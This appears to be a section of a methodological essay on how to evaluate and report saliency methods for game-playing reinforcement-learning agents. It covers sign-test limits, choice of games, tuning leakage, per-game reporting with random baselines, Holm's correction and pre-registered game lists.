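The sign test counts only which method wins each game, so it makes no assumptions about the size of the scores. If two methods are equally likely to win any game, the probability that one of them wins all n games is 2 × 0.5ⁿ, which is the smallest two-sided p-value the test can give.

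| Games | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.008 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, no result from four games can be significant. Huber and colleagues found that RISE beat the random map in all four of their games when the fill was black, but p is still 0.125. Six games are enough only if one method wins all six, since five wins give p = 0.22.

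VisionMask had higher agreement than each of its five rivals in all six games, so p is 0.031 for each comparison. Making five comparisons increases the chance of a fluke. The simplest correction divides the threshold by five, to 0.01, which no result from fewer than eight games can meet. VisionMask could also lose in many other games, since a method that wins in only 61% of all games has a 5% chance of winning six out of six.

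Tests that use the size of each lead can give smaller p-values, but they again require assumptions about how the scores are distributed. None of this limits claims about the tested games, where researchers can establish a difference in each game with enough independent states.

### How a set of games becomes unrepresentative

Huber and colleagues deliberately chose two games that DQN agents play very well and two that they play badly. This is a sensible way to find out whether the agent's skill matters, but an average over the four games reflects the researchers' decision to have weak agents in half of them.

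Zuo and colleagues designed VisionMask for expert agents and took four of the six agents they used from public collections. This made them less likely to include games without a good public agent. Suppose a method has 90% agreement in the 30 Atari games that agents play well and 60% in the other 27, which gives an average of 76% over all 57. A study that uses only well-played games would find 90%, and adding more such games would make the researchers more confident in 90% as an estimate for all 57, even though it is wrong.

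Tuning can also favour one of the test games. Huber and colleagues probably tuned their methods on Pac-Man alone. They also used Pac-Man to decide how to normalise the scores and to check which ways of choosing ten tuning states gave representative results.

The results show little sign that this helped the methods in Pac-Man. With noise as the fill, only 3 of the 14 Pac-Man scores beat the random map, compared with 11 of 14 in Breakout. On the advantage with black fill, SARFA's mean lead over the random map falls from 0.91 to 0.66 when Pac-Man is excluded, but it is still the largest of the seven variants.

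The signs of tuning are stronger for VisionMask. Zuo and colleagues compared different fills, networks and loss functions only in Super Mario Bros, and reported the results on the test states. VisionMask's insertion score is 18.6 points above its best rival's in that game, but only 0.2 to 4.3 points above in the other five. Tuning probably doesn't explain the whole lead in Super Mario Bros, because even the alternatives they tried there would have led by 2.7 to 15.6 points. Still, leaving out that game reduces the average insertion lead from 4.9 points to 2.1. Agreement was much less sensitive to the settings, so there is less reason to doubt its average.

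A field can overfit to a set of games even if no single team does. If 20 methods had the same average score over all games, were all tested on the same six, and suited games as unevenly as in the VisionMask table, the best of them would score about 13 points above its true average because it happened to suit those six. This lead would disappear on different games, but other teams could reproduce it on the same games, with new states and new agents, to the extent that it came from the games and not from luck in training.

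### Atari-5 and the difference between predicting and representing

Running all 57 Atari games takes a lot of computation, so in *Atari-5*, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) used published results to find the five games whose scores best predict an agent's median score over all 57. Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert together predict the median to within about 10%. This works because agents' scores in many Atari games are strongly correlated.

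Results for explanation methods on the same five games can't be assumed to hold for other games, because the researchers chose the five to predict how many points agents score, not how well explanations work. A saliency method can perform very differently in two games that an agent plays equally well. Huber and colleagues' agents were strong in both Breakout and Space Invaders, but with noise as the fill, five of the seven variants beat the random map on the advantage in Breakout and none did in Space Invaders.

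Scores in one game can also predict the average well without predicting scores in every other game. In the VisionMask table, the methods' scores in Ms. Pac-Man have a correlation of 0.996 with their averages over all six games, so Ms. Pac-Man alone would be enough to rank the methods by average almost perfectly. But the correlation between Ms. Pac-Man and Highway scores is −0.25, so the Ms. Pac-Man scores would be useless for choosing a method for Highway.

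An equivalent of Atari-5 for explanation methods would need many methods scored in many games with the same test. Six methods in six games are far too few to choose a subset of five games.

### Which description of the games carries over?

Reynolds starts from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's problem about induction, which is that the same observations can fit several general descriptions with different implications for the next case. VisionMask's high scores fit the description "it finds what drives agents in games", but they also fit "it finds what drives agents in games with a plain background that can serve as fill" and "it works when there is plenty of recorded play to train on". Testing a game whose background changes constantly would help to decide between the first two, while testing more games with plain backgrounds would not. VisionMask has its lowest agreement on VizDoom, the only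 3D game in the set, which is only a hint.

In Reynolds's view, we should therefore ask whether the evidence supports extending a benchmark result to stated cases under stated conditions, rather than whether the result transfers in general. That evidence can come from sampling the new cases directly, deliberately varying whatever might change the result, background knowledge about which differences matter, or repeating the test at a new level, such as another site or another family of systems.

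Reynolds also argues that whatever researchers hold back for the final test has to match the claim they are making. This applies to explanation methods too.

| Claim | What to keep out of development |
|---|---|
| The method works on other states of this agent | Whole episodes |
| It works on other agents in this game | Separately trained agents |
| It works on other levels of this game | Whole levels |
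| It works in other games | Whole games |

The recorded states Zuo and colleagues held out support only the claim in the first row, and only if they kept whole episodes together when splitting the data. They train a new VisionMask network for every agent, so the training procedure is what might carry over to another game. The five games they did not use to compare settings are some evidence that it does.

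### Designs that test the extension directly

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, the set of 16 games with generated levels. Researchers can train an agent on a limited set of levels and test it on new ones from the same generator. The generator defines the class of levels, and anyone can draw as many random samples from it as they need, which is unusual. The intervals and tests above therefore apply to new levels without the usual caveats.

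Results from a fixed set of games don't apply to new games. People designed Procgen's 16 games by hand, and a thousand levels of one game still count as one game. For the 2020 NeurIPS competition based on Procgen, the organisers therefore added four secret games. Entrants submitted their training code, and the organisers used it to train and test agents in all 20 games, so no one could tune a method to the secret games, even by accident.

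The same design would suit explanation methods. Developers would submit code that produces saliency maps, and the organisers would run it on agents in secret games, with a random map for comparison. Four games would be enough to expose a method that works only where its developers tuned it, but not to show that one method is better than another in general, because the p-value of a sign test on four games can't go below 0.125. The games would also start to lose their value as a test once the organisers published the results.

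Altered versions of familiar games are easier to make. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* used them to test agents. Researchers could test a saliency method the same way, by drawing maps for one agent in the original and altered games and checking whether the faithfulness scores drop. Several alterations of Pong should still count as one game in any claim about other games, because they share most of their objects, rules and screen layout.

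The average over altered games could also look stable while the individual scores move. Reynolds gives an example from language models, based on an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. If δ is the change in the score on one question, there are two ways to average it:

net change = mean of δ

movement = mean of |δ|

Across 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the median absolute net change was 0.0068 on a scale from 0 to 1. The median movement was 0.0678, about ten times as large. Gains on some questions mostly cancelled out losses on others. The combinations share questions and related models, so they are much weaker evidence than 32 independent results would be, but they show that this cancellation occurs in real data.

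A method might gain 20 points in an altered Pong and lose 20 in an altered Seaquest. The net change would be zero and the average movement 20 points, but anyone explaining a Seaquest agent would need to know about the loss. Both numbers would be zero for a method that fails equally badly in the original and altered versions of each game. Readers could detect that failure only by comparing the method's scores with the random baseline for each version.

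## How results are reported and what a per-game report should contain

Readers can compare a method with the random baseline in each game only if researchers publish the scores for each game. Huber et al. and Zuo et al. both did, so anyone can recalculate their averages. Kim and Park published only averages over their robot tasks. The broader evidence on reporting comes from tests of language models.

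### What AI evaluations publish and leave out

In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) asked whether a few tasks could rank agents as well as a full benchmark does. These agents are language models that use software tools for jobs such as fixing code or browsing websites. The study required every agent's result on every task, and was possible only because the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and Terminal-Bench release these results. Ndzomga puts the cost of the leaderboard's 242 runs at about $46,000, which other researchers would have to spend again if the results weren't released. According to Ndzomga, most benchmarks publish only overall scores. Where per-task results exist, they are often scattered across log files and take a lot of work to assemble.

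Per-task results, unlike overall scores, made it possible to test whether agents can be ranked using only the tasks with a pass rate between 30% and 70%. In seven of the eight benchmarks, this method cut the number of tasks by 44 to 70%, and its rankings had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.99 with those from the full set. It did not work on the eighth benchmark, SciCode, which had only about four such tasks.

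Explanation researchers should be careful about copying this shortcut. It works partly because it drops tasks that nearly every agent fails, which add little to a ranking. A game where every explanation method fails could be dropped for the same reason, but its users need to know that they can't rely on any of the methods.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 AI models on 635 benchmarks and checked what information came with each score. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold.

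Researchers may leave out less than these figures suggest. Part of the collection comes from leaderboards, so a setting that appears only in a paper's appendix could count as missing. No benchmark has a link to a preregistration, a plan published before the test, but the field for it is new and few people have had a chance to fill it in.

Evaluation Cards also links each summary score to the results behind it. Every result has a path that gives the benchmark family, any collection it belongs to, the benchmark, the part of the benchmark and the scoring rule. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" can be traced to its accuracy on the advanced part of one version, MATH-500, as listed by the website Artificial Analysis. Warnings apply to a path rather than to a benchmark's name. With the same system, SARFA's mean action agreement of 51% would link to six results, each with its own game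 and agent, and any game without a random baseline would be marked as such.

### How three formats would show SARFA's failure

SARFA's agreement in Super Mario Bros was only 16.9% in the VisionMask comparison. How easily readers could spot that failure depends on the format.

In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) tested 13 explanation methods on four models that read documents such as forms and receipts, using eight datasets and 17 scores. Because the scores use different scales, they ranked the methods separately for each combination of dataset and model and then averaged the ranks. Their critical difference diagrams place the methods along a line by mean rank, with a bar joining those that do not differ significantly.

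On the VisionMask data, SARFA would rank slightly better than LIME, with a mean rank of 4.58 out of 6 against 4.67, although LIME's agreement never falls below 72% and SARFA's is below 50% in four games. The diagram would also join all six methods with one bar, because six games are too few for any pair to differ significantly after correcting for the number of pairs. It would not show VisionMask's 79-point lead over SARFA in Super Mario Bros.

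DocXEval gives readers other ways to find such a failure. Its appendix repeats the rank diagrams for each type of task and plots curves for every dataset and model against a random order of removal. The mean scores for each dataset, which readers need to see how large a failure is, are in a linked spreadsheet that could move or disappear.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) suggests reporting the worst results, for example the worst result for any cluster of tasks, alongside the mean when rare failures have serious consequences. SARFA scores 16.9% on its worst game, but if the clusters are types of agent, the worst one (PPO) averages 33%, so a report that includes a worst-cluster result has to define the clusters. The standard deviation of 30 points would also show that the scores are uneven, but not where SARFA fails.

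Gans argues for looking beyond the mean using the example of a bridge with one span of 2 metres and one of 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long span, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Gans's model is theoretical, but the same arithmetic applies to explanations if people need them most where they work worst. If a method has 95% agreement in five games and 20% in a sixth, its mean is 82.5%. But if half of all requests for explanations come from the sixth game, the average over requests is only 57.5%.

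Chen, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *ETA*, tested a robot controller on 40 simulated tasks, with ten attempts at each, and listed the result of every task in an appendix. A per-game report in this format would list 16.9% beside "Super Mario Bros". Readers would also need a column for the random baseline to tell whether 16.9% was better than chance.

Rows also need a clear definition of success. In a second experiment in the same paper, the best model solved 92 of 130 tasks on the first attempt, and 117 when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded.

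| Format | What readers would see for SARFA | What they could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank with critical difference diagram | 4.58 out of 6, joined by a bar to every other method | That it failed badly, and where |
| Mean with spread and worst result | Mean 51%, standard deviation 30 points, worst game 16.9% | Which game was worst, unless the report names it |
| One row per game | All six scores | Whether 16.9% is better than chance, unless the row includes a baseline |

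### Before the test: the claim and the list of games

A good report starts with a claim written down before the test and combines the rows of the robot study with a baseline. In *Rigor in AI*, Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) distinguish how clearly researchers report their findings from how well those findings support their conclusions. SARFA's 16.9% agreement with this agent in Super Mario Bros is a finding from one row, and concluding that SARFA does not suit PPO agents would require more evidence.

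Researchers should also state in the claim what the method explains. Saulières distinguishes explanations of a single action, a sequence of events and an agent's whole policy. A test on single states supports claims only about single actions. A complete claim might read: "For single actions of PPO agents in these eight Atari games, the method's masks are better on sufficiency than random masks of the same size by at least 0.15." The 0.15 margin is the smallest improvement the researchers would consider useful, and they have to justify it.

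The robot study shows how to settle the rest of the plan in advance. Chen and colleagues froze the list of tasks, the models, the prompts and the limits on each attempt in a file. Their software shows no overall result until it has a record that every run is complete. They also draw no conclusions about LIBERO-Pro, a related benchmark outside the planned test.

A similar file for an explanation method would list the games, agents, seeds, fills, mask sizes, scores and summary rule. The researchers should publish it with a date. If they later have to drop a game, for example because no agent learned to play it, they should keep it in the table and state the reason.

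### One row per game

The two rows below use invented numbers. The score s is the probability the agent gives to the action being explained. Lower is better for sufficiency, and higher is better for comprehensiveness. The random map's result is in brackets after each score, and a positive lead always means the method did better than the random map.

| Game | Agent and points (random play) | Runs × states | Mask size | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Lead on sufficiency, 95% interval | Lead on comprehensiveness, 95% interval |
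|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | PPO, 380 (2) | 5 × 1,000 | 20% | 0.12 (0.56) | 0.49 (0.14) | 0.44 (0.38 to 0.50) | 0.35 (0.27 to 0.43) |
| Seaquest | PPO, 1,900 (80) | 5 × 1,000 | 20% | 0.41 (0.42) | 0.22 (0.12) | 0.01 (−0.09 to 0.11) | 0.10 (0.02 to 0.18) |

In Breakout, the method clearly beats the random map on both scores. In Seaquest, hiding the marked part hurts the agent somewhat more than hiding a random part, but showing the agent only the marked part is no better than showing it only a random part. The Seaquest masks probably include something the agent uses and leave out something else it needs. Averaging the two scores would hide this difference between them.

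The intervals come from differences between training runs, not between states. In Seaquest, the method's leads on sufficiency with the five agents were 0.10, −0.06, 0.03, −0.09 and 0.07. Their mean is 0.01 and their standard deviation is 0.082. For five runs the 95% interval is:

mean ± 2.776 × standard deviation / √5

This gives 0.01 ± 0.10. The interval is rough with only five runs, so the report should print the five leads as well.

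Each row also needs a note with details such as the fill, the number of episodes and how the researchers chose the states. If some agents output probabilities and others output action values, their leads are in different units, so a report that puts them on one scale should explain how.

### From the rows to a summary

A plot makes the rows easier to compare. Each game gets one row, with a large point for its average lead over the random map, a bar for the interval and small points for the individual agents. A vertical line marks zero. The games are sorted by lead, with the worst at the top, so readers see the failures first. Sorting by raw score could put a game with a high random baseline among the successes.

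For RISE's insertion scores with noise as the fill, Space Invaders and Frostbite would be at the top, left of the zero line, and Pac-Man and Breakout would be below them, to the right. Each lead is in its agent's own units, so which side of zero a game falls on matters more than its place in the order.

The text should then name every game in which the method did not clearly beat the random map. When a game's interval includes zero, the margin of 0.15 helps to show whether the method failed or the test was too small to decide. In Seaquest, the whole interval for sufficiency is below 0.15, so the method has probably failed to reach a useful lead. An interval from −0.05 to 0.40 would have been inconclusive, and the report should say so instead of calling it a failure.

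The summary comes after the per-game results and states how it was calculated and how much it varies when each game is left out in turn. For SARFA's published scores, it could read: "Mean action agreement, with equal weight for each game, was 51.0%. Leaving out one game at a time gives means between 41.6% and 57.8%. The lowest score was 16.9%, in Super Mario Bros." VisionMask's mean of 96.5% varies less, from 95.8% to 98.2%. These ranges are not confidence intervals for other games; SARFA's confidence interval was much wider than its leave-one-out range.

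Finally, the researchers should release the individual scores behind the reported results. Ndzomga asks benchmark operators for a single plain file with one row for each pair of agent and task. For explanation methods, each row would hold one score for one method on one state, with columns for the game, agent, seed, episode, step, method, fill, mask size, type of score and value. Six methods and a random map, tested on two scores with five agents in each of six games and 1,000 states per agent, would produce 420,000 rows, which an ordinary laptop can handle. Other researchers could then try another summary, recalculate the intervals or check whether a failure comes from a few episodes. The release should also include the agents' saved weights.

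### Too many plots

Testing six methods on 20 games with two scores gives 240 results, and few readers will study them all. The main text needs only the rows and plots for the method that the claim is about, plus the comparison with the best rival. The other methods' results can go in an appendix.

Evaluation Cards deals with the same problem by offering two views of the same records. One gives policymakers short explanations in plain language, and the other gives researchers the settings and scores. Reuel and colleagues based the design on interviews with 12 people who work with evaluations. So far they have only favourable comments from participants and have not systematically tested how well readers understand the two views. One advantage of the design is that the short version can't become inconsistent with the data, because both views draw on the same file.

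### Multiple comparisons

Suppose a method is no better or worse than a random map in any of 20 games. If researchers test each game at the usual threshold of 0.05, they have a 64% chance of finding a significant difference in at least one game. A reported result such as "the method works in Frostbite" could therefore be due to chance.

Holm's correction, which Saifullah and colleagues use, limits this risk. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest. With six games, they compare the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, and they stop at the first one that is above its threshold. Suppose the p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.40. Five are below 0.05, but only three pass, because the fourth, 0.020, is above its threshold of 0.05/3, or about 0.017.

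Comparing every method with every other makes the correction much stricter. The 13 methods in DocXEval form 78 pairs, so the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/78, or about 0.0006. The study compares pairs with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses both which method won and how the differences rank by size. With n combinations of dataset and model, the smallest possible p-value is 2 × 0.5ⁿ, the same as for the sign test, so a pair needs at least 12 combinations to pass. The question-answering task had only four, from one dataset and four models, and the study reports only ranks for it. The six methods in the VisionMask comparison form 15 pairs and would need at least ten games.

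Even 12 combinations may be weaker evidence than they seem, because the four models in DocXEval use the same datasets and their results are probably related.

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by running fewer tests. If the claim is that one method beats a random map on sufficiency, eight games require eight comparisons. They can still report all other results descriptively, without saying whether they are significant. Leaving out rows to reduce the number of comparisons would be a mistake, because the correction applies only to the claims being tested. A game that misses the corrected threshold counts as a failure only if its interval rules out a useful lead.

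### The freedom to pick favourable games

Complete rows do not help if the researchers chose the games to suit the method. Using SARFA's six scores, a paper that covered only VizDoom, Highway and Seaquest would report a mean of 73%, while one that covered the other three games would report 29%, even though every row in both papers would be correct.

A dated list of games prevents researchers from making this choice after they have seen the results, but they could still try the method in 20 games first and then list the best six. They should report every game they used during development, including those they abandoned. Better still, they could name a larger set, such as the 57 Atari games, pick the test games from it with a random number generator, and publish the seed with the list so that anyone could repeat the draw. Some of the games might have no capable agent, and training one takes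 time and money. The researchers could exclude such games before the draw by a stated rule, such as a minimum score for the agent, but their claim would then cover only games that meet the rule.
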